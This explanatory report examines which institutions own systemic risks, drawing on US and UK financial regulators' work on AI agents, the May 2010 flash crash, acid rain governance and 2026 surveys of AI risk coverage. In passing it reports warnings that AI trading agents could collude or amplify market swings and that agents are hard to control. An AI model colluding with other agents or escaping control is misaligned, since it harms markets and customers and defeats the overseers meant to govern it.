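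GE Capital shows that designation can work as an incentive, since a company can escape it by becoming less dangerous. The requirement to estimate a company's chance of failure is harder to defend. AIG had the highest possible credit rating at its peak, so an assessment then might well have found its failure too unlikely to worry about. The Council was meant to oversee companies whose failure would be very damaging, even if it looked improbable.

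The Council's policy has also changed with the party in power. Its 2012 guidance focused on individual companies. In 2019 it decided to deal first with risky activities across a market and to designate a company only as a last resort, after comparing costs and benefits. It dropped those conditions in 2023, and in March 2026 voted unanimously to propose restoring them. The proposal would also give a company under review, or its regulators, 180 days to fix the problem. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* notes that the Council has not designated a company in over a decade.

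One good reason to start with activities is that if the Council designates one seller of swaps, its competitors can go on selling them more cheaply, whereas a rule about swaps covers every seller. Another is that some risks aren't caused by any single company. But under the proposal, the Council would ask a risky activity's regulator to act, and if the regulator refused, the Council could only make a public recommendation. If the activity has no regulator, the Council can suggest a law to Congress. The approach is therefore weakest when a risk has no owner, unless the Council is willing to designate companies instead.

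In July 2026 the Council was still working on the final guidance, according to the US Treasury's *Readout* (2026). The proposal would also make the Council treat obstacles to economic growth, including burdensome regulation, as possible threats to financial stability.

The Council's work on AI has a similar emphasis. It is using four working groups, including one on AI, to develop a "pro-growth agenda", according to minutes from FSOC (2025). PYMNTS's *Financial Stability Council Trains Its Lens on Cyberattacks and AI* reports that the AI group is supposed to find valuable uses of AI for the agencies and encourage discussion with industry about adopting it responsibly. The Council has also discussed what AI means for cybersecurity, jobs and capital markets. Someone could therefore raise the danger of interacting AI agents at the Council, but it would have trouble doing much about an AI developer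 because it can designate only companies whose business is mainly financial.

### The UK Committee's work on AI

In April 2026 the Bank of England rejected a British parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. It was already simulating herding, in which AI agents all make the same trades at once, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

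By November, the Bank of England's main assessment included interactions between AI agents. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them, and observed that financial firms increasingly depend on the same technologies and providers. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) explains that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee was concerned that agents could move deposits and investments faster than banks and regulators could respond, even if each agent worked as intended. If a million customers had agents that each moved £5,000 after reading the same bad news about a bank, the bank could lose £5 billion of deposits before its managers had met.

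This warning is mostly about the future, as the Committee considers the current use of agents in the most important financial functions to be limited. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 80% of the firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, and only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. The Bank is studying AI portfolio managers in simulated markets with the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. Jonathan Hall, one of the Committee's outside members, has warned that trading agents could collude or make market swings worse, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. Automated trading contributed to a sudden crash in May 2010.

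Within finance, the Committee comes close to owning this risk. It has a legal duty to look for dangers to the whole system, and it can get information from the regulators and press them to limit what banks let agents do. But the Committee has noted that it is unclear who should compensate a customer when an agent makes a bad transaction. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), the Financial Conduct Authority warns that agents can blur the line between regulated and unregulated services. Hedgeweek reports that Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, has suggested that agents may need their own rules.

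The Committee has much less influence over the companies that make the models. In September, Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, called for an AI "kill switch" before regulation is in place (Popowicz, 2026). He also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, and in that role he has urged governments to support the safe release of advanced models (FSB, 2026). He can only urge this because no financial regulator can order a developer to delay a model. Under a 2023 British law, the Treasury can designate technology suppliers as critical to finance, and the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority can then set rules for the services those suppliers provide to financial firms. Those rules would not cover a customer's personal agent, even if it ran on the same model.

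## The flash crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5–6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. Trading programs much simpler than today's AI agents produced most of the fall, and most of these programs worked as designed. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversaw the share markets involved, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversaw the markets for futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Their staffs reconstructed the afternoon in a joint report of September 2010, which appears in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

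### From futures to shares

The sudden fall began in the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of 500 large American companies. One contract was worth about $55,000 that day, and all E-Mini contracts traded on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which CME Group owns. Prices had been slipping since the morning because of worries about Greek government debt.

| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
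| By 2:30 | Standing offers to buy E-Minis have shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion |
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-speed traders, who had bought some of these contracts, begin selling them; the E-Mini falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-speed traders make almost half of all trades, mostly with one another; the E-Mini falls by another 1.7% |
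| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software stops E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price starts to recover |
| 2:45–3:00 | Some shares collapse, then most return to about their earlier prices |
| 2:51 | The mutual fund company's program finishes |

The E-Mini's fall spread to share prices through arbitrage, the practice of buying something where it is cheap and selling its equivalent where it costs more. Traders bought the E-Mini and sold either the shares in the index or a fund that held them.

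Many firms' programs then stopped trading in shares. A sudden price move can mean that the incoming data are wrong, so a careful firm sets its program to pause until somebody has checked. When many firms paused together, few buyers were left. Some sell orders met only stub quotes, placeholder offers at absurd prices that dealers posted because exchange rules required them to quote a price. Mary Schapiro, the SEC's chair, reported two weeks later that Procter & Gamble had fallen by about 36%. Another share had opened above $40, traded at a penny and closed above $40 again.

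After the close, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% above or below the last price before that period. The cancellations affected 286 securities, according to the SEC. If a share had stood at $40, sales at $16 or less were cancelled, so someone who sold it for $17 did not get it back.

### How sensible rules combined

The mutual fund company's program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or speed. Within the previous twelve months, the company had made a sale at least as large using both people and programs that considered price, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell. This time, the same number took about twenty minutes.

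Trading volume was a poor guide to how much selling the market could absorb. A program set to sell 9% of volume sells 1,800 contracts a minute when traders exchange 20,000. If high-speed traders then start passing the same contracts back and forth and volume rises to 100,000, the program sells 9,000, although no new buyers have arrived. High-speed traders keep their holdings small and sell quickly when they reach a limit, often to one another. In the fourteen seconds before the pause, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

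The last drop took half a second. Sales of 1,100 contracts, equal to about 1% of the standing offers to buy that morning, pushed the price down 12.75 points, or 1.2%. Nearly half of that drop came in five milliseconds, as stop orders took effect. A stop order is an instruction to sell once the price falls to a certain level, so each one can push the price down far enough to trigger the next.

The exchange's software checked for this kind of cascade and paused trading for five seconds. The pause gave traders time to place new offers to buy, and the price rose afterwards even though the mutual fund company still had about 40,000 contracts to sell.

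### The dispute over causes

Daly's *The Telltale Trade* identifies the company as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager. The joint report put its sale at the start of the crash. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reports that Waddell & Reed denied disrupting the market. CME Group (2010) also defended the sale as a legitimate hedge, noting that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. The second figure is weak evidence that the sale was harmless, because the program adjusted its sales to stay near 9% of volume, however many contracts that meant selling.

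The size of the sale can't explain the crash on its own, since the company sold more than half of its contracts while the price was recovering. The small number of buyers at 2:45 and the speed at which the program sold to them mattered more.

Many people at first blamed high-speed traders. Andrei Kirilenko, an economist at the CFTC, and his colleagues tested this with the exchange's records of every E-Mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. They found that high-speed traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. In the thirteen minutes before the pause, longer-term sellers sold over 80,000 contracts more than they bought, about fifteen times the usual amount for that time of day. Longer-term buyers took only about 50,000. High-speed traders did not create this gap of 30,000, and their combined holdings, which peaked at about 3,300, were too small to fill it. But they made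 it worse by raising the trading volume that the sell program was following.

In 2015, American prosecutors added a third suspect, Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London. They accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016. On 6 May 2010, his program displayed fake sell orders worth up to $200 million, at times more than a fifth of all the sell orders visible in the E-Mini. But he switched the program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall, and had used it on many other days without a crash. He probably helped to drive buyers away, but he seems unlikely to have been the main cause.

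Sarao's part in the crash complicates the idea that only lawful, well-behaved programs were involved, and the stub quotes were a defect that regulators could have removed beforehand. But the interaction between the sell program, the high-speed traders and the stop orders explains the E-Mini's steep fall in the last few seconds much better than either Sarao or the stub quotes do.

### Who was responsible for the combined market

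In the futures market, CME Group was a capable owner of the risk. It could see every E-Mini order, had rules against this kind of cascade, and could stop trading within milliseconds.

Shares traded on about ten exchanges and dozens of private venues. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares under its own rules, but the same shares kept trading elsewhere. A rule for halting the whole market, introduced after the crash of October 1987, required the Dow Jones index to fall by 10%. The Dow fell about 9% at its lowest point, and after 2:30 in the afternoon even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading.

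The SEC had a duty to oversee all these venues and could require them to adopt common trading halts, as it did soon after the crash. Its failure to act earlier looks more like neglect than the lack of an institutional owner, although it had begun a broad review of the stock markets in January 2010.

The link between futures and shares is a better example of a risk with no clear owner. After the 1987 crash, a presidential task force concluded that the two were in effect one market, and that one agency should coordinate the few rules that mattered to both. The government instead set up a working group of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC, but the group had no power over the markets. In 2010, each regulator could still do its own job fully without anyone watching how a fall in one market would affect the other.

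No one held the combined records. The CFTC could get the E-Mini data from a single exchange. For shares, Thomases recounts in *A Step in the Right Direction*, dozens of regulators spent four months working through separate records that did not match and were sometimes wrong. If two exchanges' clocks differed by a second, their records alone could not show which sale came first. The CFTC and SEC did not publish their full findings on about half an hour of trading until 30 September.

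### Halts and price bands

| Repair | In place | Time after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling extreme trades | Evening of 6 May 2010 | Hours |
| Five-minute halts in single shares | June 2010 | Five weeks |
| Ban on stub quotes | December 2010 | Seven months |
| Price bands | From April 2013 | Almost three years |
| Consolidated audit trail | July 2024 | Fourteen years |

Under the first new rule, if the price of a share in the S&P 500 moved by 10% within five minutes, every exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes. The SEC soon extended the rule to more shares and to many funds. Markets Media's *Regulation and Exchange Technology Putting Up Guardrails* notes that the SEC also banned stub quotes and "naked" access, in which a broker lets a customer trade directly on an exchange without checking the orders.

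A single mistaken trade at an extreme price could trigger one of these halts. Price bands prevent the trade itself. For most large companies' shares, the band is 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes, so a share that has averaged $40 can trade only between $38 and $42. If the price stays at either limit for fifteen seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

The SEC's price bands fixed one harmful interaction but can cause a smaller one when many shares hit them together. On the morning of 24 August 2015, as markets fell worldwide, exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Traders who could not get a price for the shares inside a fund had trouble judging what the fund was worth, which probably made some funds fall further.

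Regulators also lowered the threshold for halting the whole market from a 10% fall to 7%, now measured by the S&P 500. Futures on the index stop at the same time, so this rule does apply to both markets. It halted trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, and trading resumed each time.

### The consolidated audit trail

The SEC proposed a shared record of trading on 26 May 2010, less than three weeks after the crash. It explained in the Federal Register's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012) that regulators had to "cobble together disparate data" from many systems. The new record would follow each order from the customer's broker through every exchange it reached until it was executed, changed or cancelled.

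The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 but left the exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees brokers, to design the system together. The SEC approved their plan in 2016. The first contractor missed the 2017 deadline for starting, and a FINRA subsidiary later replaced it. The exchanges and FINRA reported the system complete on 15 July 2024.

By then the argument was mostly about money. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) compares its 2016 estimate of $55.8 million a year with a 2025 budget of more than $248 million. The plan's estimate was about 15 trillion records a year, but the system received 154 trillion in 2024. After cuts, the 2026 budget is about $156 million.

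Those who paid had little control over the costs. Each exchange has one vote on the committee that runs the system, and FINRA complained that four groups of exchanges held 21 of the 27 votes. Brokers have no vote. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's arrangement for sharing the costs as "arbitrary and capricious", according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* explains that one of the SEC's main mistakes was not properly justifying its decision to let exchanges pass their share on to brokers. An interim arrangement now splits the system's cost for each trade equally among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker, but brokers stop paying after March 2028.

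On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind the rule that created the consolidated audit trail, according to Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). The audit trail would continue under the SEC, which would take it over from 29 exchanges and associations and depend on Congress to pay for it, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The proposal would give the audit trail a single owner. Comments are due by 25 January 2027.

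The system's records have limits even when they are complete. To protect privacy, the SEC decided in January 2026 that the system need no longer hold customers' names, so regulators can follow one customer's trades by a code but must ask a broker who the customer is. Under the new proposal, most clocks would have to be within 50 milliseconds of official time, so two firms' records could disagree by a tenth of a second, twenty times as long as the E-Mini's final plunge. More importantly, because the system covers shares and share options but not futures, it would not include the E-Mini sales that set off the flash crash. Investigators would still have to combine its data with the CFTC's.

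### Why some repairs were quick

Once all the exchanges had agreed on the trigger, each could program the halt into its own computers. The rule cost little, and every exchange wanted to avoid having to cancel trades again. It also worked even if nobody knew why prices had fallen, so regulators could introduce it months before they finished investigating.

The audit trail required competing exchanges and many brokers to report in one format and to keep funding the system every year. Regulators got most of the benefit, while the companies building the system paid for it and had reason to argue over each one's share. The SEC could order the companies to cooperate, but for years it did not take on the work itself.

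Both kinds of repair relied on institutions that existed before the crash. Only members can trade directly on an exchange, and everyone else must go through a broker that has records of its customers. Investigators could therefore trace 75,000 contracts to one company and sort about 15,000 trading accounts by how they behaved. Exchanges could also already halt trading, whereas platforms for AI agents have no shared arrangement for halting the agents' activity.

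The exchanges also had rules that let them cancel trades. Money and shares did not change hands until three days after a trade, so cancelling it the same evening mostly meant deleting an entry. But a trader who had bought a share cheaply and already sold it elsewhere could lose the purchase and still have to deliver the share. Some firms told the joint investigation that they had stopped trading during the crash because they feared such cancellations. That September, the exchanges therefore adopted clearer rules about which trades they would cancel.

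## Acid rain and tall smokestacks

Exchanges cancelled the worst trades on the evening of the flash crash, but nobody can recall sulphur dioxide, a gas that coal plants emit, once it has left the chimney. In the air it turns into acid, which rain can bring down hundreds of miles away. From 1970, American air-quality law let coal plants comply cheaply by using tall smokestacks to send the gas further away.

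### How taller stacks satisfied the law

Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, EPA set limits on the concentration of certain pollutants in outdoor air, and each state wrote a plan to meet them. Monitors near the ground determined whether an area complied, as GAO explains in *Information on Tall Smokestacks and Their Contribution to Interstate Transport* (2011). A plant could lower the readings by emitting less gas or by releasing it higher up. A textbook approximation for the highest concentration at ground level is

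C ≈ kQ / (uH²)

where Q is the amount emitted each second, u is the wind speed, H is the height the smoke reaches and k depends on turbulence. If H doubles, the concentration falls to a quarter and Q stays the same. A plant at four times the limit could therefore comply without removing any sulphur.

The United States had two smokestacks taller than 500 feet (152 metres) in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985. At the end of 2010, coal plants had 284 stacks of at least that height, a third of them in five states along the Ohio River valley. The tallest, in Indiana, was 1,038 feet (316 metres).

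The count for 2010 is a poor measure of pollution because many of the newest stacks replaced old ones at plants that had just installed scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the exhaust. The experts GAO consulted also had trouble separating the effect of height from the effects of weather, temperature and total emissions. But they agreed that tall stacks generally spread pollution further.

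An official in Ohio could truthfully report that the local air had improved, while an official in New York could measure the acid in the rain but had no authority over a plant in Ohio. The limits covered only gas in the air, not acid in water, so even a downwind state could meet them while its lakes lost their fish.

In 1977, Congress responded by barring states from giving a plant credit for stack height beyond "good engineering practice", roughly the height that stops nearby buildings from dragging smoke to the ground. For newer stacks, the usual formula is the building's height plus one and a half times its height or width, whichever is less. A boiler house 200 feet high and 300 feet wide would justify a stack of 500 feet. The owner could still build to 800 feet, but the state had to set the emission limit as if the top 300 feet did not exist. EPA took until 1985 to finish the detailed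 rules. The rules removed a reason to build higher but did not make older plants cleaner. In 2010, more than half the boilers connected to tall stacks still had no scrubber.

The 1977 law also let a downwind state petition EPA to act against specific plants in other states. EPA turned down petitions from New York, Pennsylvania and Maine in the 1980s. Another section of the act let EPA require cuts in pollution that endangered a foreign country, but EPA never used it for acid rain. American inaction after 1977 therefore looks partly like neglect. Canada had to rely on diplomacy, and its prime minister, Brian Mulroney, repeatedly pressed President Reagan about acid rain.

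### Scandinavia's lakes

Europe had no common regulator responsible for acid rain. In October 1967 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén published a newspaper article accusing Europe's nations of "chemical warfare". He linked the growing acidity of Scandinavian rain and lakes to sulphur dioxide from other countries, including Britain. Much of his evidence came from a network of rain gauges that a colleague had set up to study how the atmosphere fertilised crops.

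*Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019) describes how Sweden raised the matter at the OECD, an organisation of mostly Western industrial countries. Most members of its air pollution committee thought sulphur dioxide was a local problem that tall stacks would solve. The Swedish delegate changed their minds by pointing out that radioactive material from Chinese nuclear tests had crossed continents.

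Some of the science was already known, but knowledge alone had not given anyone a reason to act. The chemist Robert Angus Smith had described acidic rain around Manchester in 1852, and by 1963 Eville Gorham had worked out much of its effect on lakes. Gorham called the response to his work a "thundering silence".

Eleven countries then jointly measured the transport of sulphur. They concluded in 1977 that emissions from other European countries measurably affected the air in each of them. A Norwegian research programme linked this sulphur to the loss of salmon and trout. In 1979, Eastern and Western governments signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution under the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The convention obliged them only to "endeavour to limit" pollution, but it came with a shared monitoring programme.

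### Tracing sulphur across borders

The programme, called EMEP, began in 1977. It collects countries' emission figures, measures pollution in air and rain, and uses weather data to model where it goes. InforMEA, a United Nations information service on environmental treaties, counts more than 200 stations in 40 countries. During the Cold War EMEP had one modelling centre in Norway and another in Moscow, so neither side had to rely on the other's calculations.

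A station can measure how much sulphur falls on a country but not where it came from, so modellers estimate the share of each country's emissions that lands at home and in each other country. Suppose country A emits 100 units of sulphur a year. In the model, 30% of this falls in A and 20% in its neighbour B. Country B emits 20 units, of which 10% falls in A and 40% in B.

| | Falls in A | Falls in B | Falls elsewhere | Total |
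|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emitted by A | 30 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| Emitted by B | 2 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 32 | 28 | 60 | 120 |

Negotiators called such tables "blame matrices". Country B receives 28 units, and 20 of them come from A. B would still receive 20 if it closed all its own plants, but 18 if A halved its emissions and B did nothing. If the stations in B measured 40 units instead of 28, either a government had misreported its emissions or the model's winds were wrong.

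The programme was at first funded by United Nations money and voluntary contributions, which UNECE's *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution* (1984) calls inadequate. The protocol replaced them with compulsory yearly contributions, which governments could pay in cash or in kind. Under the scale that applied from 1995, Germany paid 18.47%, Britain 8.61% and Norway 1.13%. Wealth seems to have mattered more than pollution, since Poland, which burned a great deal of coal, paid less than Switzerland. The consolidated audit trail never had a settled funding scale like this.

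### The sulphur protocols

Some of the countries most eager to act formed what Grennfelt and colleagues call a "club" within the convention, which led to a protocol in 1985. The protocol required each party to cut its sulphur emissions, or the amount crossing its borders, by 30% between 1980 and 1993. Britain and the United States did not join it.

Requiring the same percentage cut from every country ignores where the sulphur lands. The next protocol, in 1994, therefore started from critical loads, the amounts of acid that ecosystems can absorb without lasting damage. If B's lakes in the example can tolerate 15 units, A has to cut its emissions from 100 to 75 even if B emits nothing. Negotiators used a computer model to find the cheapest combination of cuts across Europe. Britain signed this protocol.

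European sulphur dioxide emissions have fallen by at least 80% since their peaks around 1980 to 1990, but the protocols were not the only cause. In Eastern Europe, most of the fall followed the collapse of communist industry, and the members of the 1985 club already wanted to act. West Germany acted quickly after a scientist warned in 1980 that acid was killing its forests, a danger newspapers often exaggerated. This quick response fits Buzbee's theory.

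Still, the arrangement gave the risk an owner, at least among the countries that signed. EMEP supplied the information, and the protocols required those countries to limit their emissions. National governments kept the power to enforce the limits, since no international body could order a British power station to install a scrubber.

### Trading sulphur in the United States

The United States gave one agency the duty to reduce acid rain, along with the information and power to do it. In 1990 Congress told EPA to limit the total sulphur dioxide from power plants and to issue a fixed number of allowances each year, each good for one ton. Monitors measured the gas before it left the smokestack, so a taller stack no longer helped a plant comply. A plant that emitted more than its allowances covered paid a fine, initially $2,000 for each excess ton.

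Plants could buy and sell allowances. Suppose two plants must each cut 10,000 tons, at a cost of $200 a ton for the first plant and $600 a ton for the second. If each made its own cuts, they would spend $8 million in total. If the first plant instead cuts 20,000 tons and sells 10,000 allowances to the second at $400 each, the same reduction costs $4 million, and each saves $2 million.

| Year | Sulphur dioxide from US power plants, million tons |
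|---|---|
| 1980 | 17.2 |
| 1990 | 15.7 |
| 2014 | 3.1 |
| 2024 | 0.6 |

The first three figures follow from EPA's *SO₂ Trends* (2016) and cover plants in the trading programme. The last comes from EPA's *Power Plant Data Highlights* (2025).

The states with the largest sources in 1990, mostly in the Ohio River valley, generally made the biggest cuts, although trading could have left the dirtiest plants running upwind of the most sensitive lakes. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group that favours emissions trading, reported that the early reductions went beyond the legal requirement and cost a fraction of what people had projected.

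But trading does not explain the whole decline, because by 2014 plants were emitting about a third of the 8.95 million tons that the permanent cap allowed. EPA also credits later rules and changes in the energy industry. Between 2010 and 2024, coal generation fell by 62%, and sulphur dioxide per unit of coal power fell by roughly 69%.

The trend reversed in 2025. Reilly (2026) reports in *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power* that coal plants emitted 705,000 tons that year, over 18% more than the year before. Experts he interviewed attributed the rise largely to growing demand for electricity, partly from data centres. An EPA spokesperson said it was misleading to single out one year from a long decline.

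### The good neighbour provision

American states' conflict over pollution that crosses their borders now mainly concerns ozone, which forms in sunlight from nitrogen oxides and other gases. In 1970 the Clean Air Act called only for "intergovernmental cooperation" on interstate pollution, according to *Interstate Air Pollution Governance in the United States*. The present good neighbour provision requires each state's plan to prohibit emissions that contribute significantly to another state's failure to meet an air-quality standard. If a state's plan is inadequate, EPA must write one.

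The word "significantly" is hard to apply when dozens of states pollute one another. In a 2011 rule, EPA first identified the states that contributed at least 1% of the permitted concentration at a monitor in another state. It then required whatever cuts their power plants could make below a certain cost per ton. If two states sent equal pollution to a city but only one had already installed good controls, the other would have to cut more. An appeals court objected that each state should be responsible only for its own share of the pollution. In 2014 the Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to two, accepting cost as a reasonable basis for dividing the cuts among states.

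Cost became a legal issue again ten years later. EPA's Good Neighbor Plan of 2023 set limits for power plants and, for the first time, other industries in 23 states. Lower courts then suspended EPA's rejection of several states' own plans, so the federal plan could not apply there. In June 2024 the Supreme Court blocked EPA from enforcing the plan against the states and companies that had asked for a stay. The majority held that EPA had probably failed to explain whether the same cost limits made sense with fewer states, as Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Air Transport Rules* (2026) recounts. EPA suspended the plan everywhere that November.

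The Trump administration is now dismantling it. In January 2026, EPA's *Interstate Transport Plan Review for the 2015 Ozone NAAQS* (2026) proposed to approve the plans of eight upwind states, and the agency said it would deal with the remaining states separately during the year. Under EPA's *Proposed Approval of State Plans to Address Cross-State Transport* (2026), a state faces further review only if it adds at least one part per billion of ozone in another state. The 1% test had set the threshold at 0.7, because the standard is 70. Ten states that each added 0.9 would together add 9 parts per billion, and none would face further review. Small contributions can add up here, as they did in the mixtures of hormone-like chemicals.

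EPA says the data show that the eight states are not interfering with their neighbours' air. Environmental groups reply that the agency is rewarding bad neighbours, according to an Associated Press story in the San Mateo Daily Journal. In March, a federal appeals court cancelled EPA's earlier rejection of Texas's plan because the agency had not settled how it would judge such plans. The risk has an owner, since EPA has the duty, the models and the legal power to act. The parties dispute how much EPA must do, and that can change with each administration.

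### What helped, and whether it applies to software

Acid rain came from fairly few large sources. The trading programme covered 3,236 generating units in 2023, according to EPA's *Program Basics*, and each had a fixed address and a known operator. The most advanced AI models also come from a small number of companies with large data centres, so a regulator could find the developers. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can become a new source of risk, and the developer may be in a country that hasn't joined any agreement.

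Regulators could also measure the sulphur that came down. All the sulphur that goes up has to land somewhere, so the rows and columns of a blame matrix must agree. Digital files have no such total to balance, because copying a file leaves the original intact, and a fake photograph may carry no trace of the model that made it. The comparison works better for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer's logs can record each use, somewhat like a monitor inside a smokestack. Other people have to be able to check those logs, however.

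The third advantage was that companies could estimate the cost of cutting emissions. A study that GAO cites put the cost of controls for sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and particles at $107 million for a new 500-megawatt coal plant and up to $165 million for an existing one. A wet scrubber can remove 80–99% of the sulphur dioxide, so a legislature could compare the cost with the benefit. AI developers know the cost of some precautions, such as filtering training data, but not how much harm those precautions prevent, especially once other people fine-tune the model.

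A coal plant stops emitting as soon as it closes, although lakes can take decades to recover. When a developer withdraws an AI model, however, copies that people have already downloaded keep working.

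## How much is uncovered, and proposals to assign responsibility

Nobody has a complete list of AI risks that shows who is responsible for each. Several surveys from 2026 come close, measuring how often official documents mention a risk, whom experts hold responsible and what arrangements countries have made, but none measured ownership directly.

### What US federal documents cover

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) analysed 684 federal documents about AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including both laws in force and proposals. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated how fully each document covered 24 risks and 14 economic sectors. A few sentences on a risk counted as a mention, while detailed coverage required specific measures.

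| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Governance failure | 267 | 107 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1 |

Multi-agent risks include collusion between agents and failures that cascade from one to the next. Only 1.3% of the documents mention them.

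The study also compared the attention each sector gets with experts' ratings of how vulnerable it is. For one risk and one sector, the gap is

gap = (v − 1)/4 − s

where v is the vulnerability rating, from 1 to 5, and s is the share of documents on that risk that also mention the sector. Experts typically gave finance a 5 for fraud, but only 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance, so the gap is about 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Across all the risks, finance had the widest gap of any sector.

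That figure can be used to rank sectors but not to measure how much regulation is missing, because the gap would close only if every federal document on fraud mentioned finance, which nobody would want. The collection also leaves out most general laws, many of which apply to American banks. A bill on training procurement staff counts as much as a major executive order. The researchers compared Claude's judgement with that of human reviewers on only six documents before relying on it.

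### Whom experts hold responsible

The vulnerability ratings came from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and could revise their own.

The experts gave developers of general-purpose models a typical responsibility rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk, and gave "governance actors" similar ratings. They gave members of the public affected by AI a 2 or 3, although they considered this group, along with users, the most vulnerable.

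This only partly answers the question of who is responsible. "Governance actors" covers governments, regulators and standards bodies, so the experts could agree that this group is responsible without agreeing on which of its members should act. They also gave a single rating for responsibility, which the survey defined as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, so the results don't distinguish actors who should act from those who could. Saeri and colleagues warn of an "accountability sink", in which many actors share a responsibility and none takes it up.

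More research would not settle every disagreement. One dispute was over whether companies that supply computing power or data should be responsible for multi-agent risks, which depends on how far back along a supply chain liability should extend. The panel was also fairly narrow, with 79% of its members from Europe or North America, and as few as 34 experts rated some of the risks.

### Countries, laws and company policies

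The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed how ready 24 countries are to deal with risks from advanced AI. The conference is a Beijing-based organisation, and contributors included Chinese companies and universities as well as foreign researchers. They looked for public evidence on 130 points, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents, and used it to place each country in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators. The top two tiers count as "relatively stable arrangements".

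| Arrangement | Share of the 24 countries in the top two tiers |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Coordination between agencies | More than half |
| Emergency response and later review | About 40% |
| Permissions and responsibility for AI agents | About a third |
| Warning other countries and joint exercises | Under 30% |
| Reporting of incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
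| Boundaries of responsibility | About a quarter |

Countries are evidently better at setting up committees and standards than at deciding who does what when something goes wrong. The numbers are rough, however. Each EU regulation counts separately for France, Germany and Italy, so a single law can improve all three countries' results. A country may also have an arrangement even if the document for it is missing. The sample overrepresents rich countries, which did better, so the world as a whole is probably less prepared.

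In another exercise, an analyst scored 21 laws, voluntary frameworks and company policies on their coverage of 29 risks, from 0 (no mention) to 3 (enforceable measures). The average was 0.64, and only 2% of the scores were 3s, nearly all of them for EU laws. Anthropic's safety policy scored higher than the EU AI Act on keeping AI systems under control. It scored close to zero on economic risks; companies are unlikely to write binding rules about their own market power.

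The low average makes coverage look worse than it is. If one of the 21 texts dealt fully with each risk and the other 20 ignored it, every risk would have enforceable rules, but the average would be only 3/21, or 0.14. The average would be higher, at 1, if all 21 texts merely mentioned every risk, even though none of them would require anyone to act.

Counting the documents that mention a risk doesn't show whether any institution is responsible for it. For example, nine mentions of multi-agent risks don't show whether competition law covers pricing agents that learn to collude. Finding out whether a risk has an owner requires examining each risk separately in each country. The surveys are useful for deciding where to look first.

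### A body for whatever nobody else covers

The most direct proposal is to make one body responsible for any risk that nobody else covers, until that body finds the risk a permanent owner.

Britain already does something similar for national emergencies. Each major risk has a lead government department, and the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government, steps in when the lead is unclear. In 2024 the official inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic concluded that a single department could not prepare for an emergency that affected the whole country. Naming a lead department had not been enough, because it lacked authority over everyone else involved. The inquiry recommended that the Cabinet Office lead on such risks.

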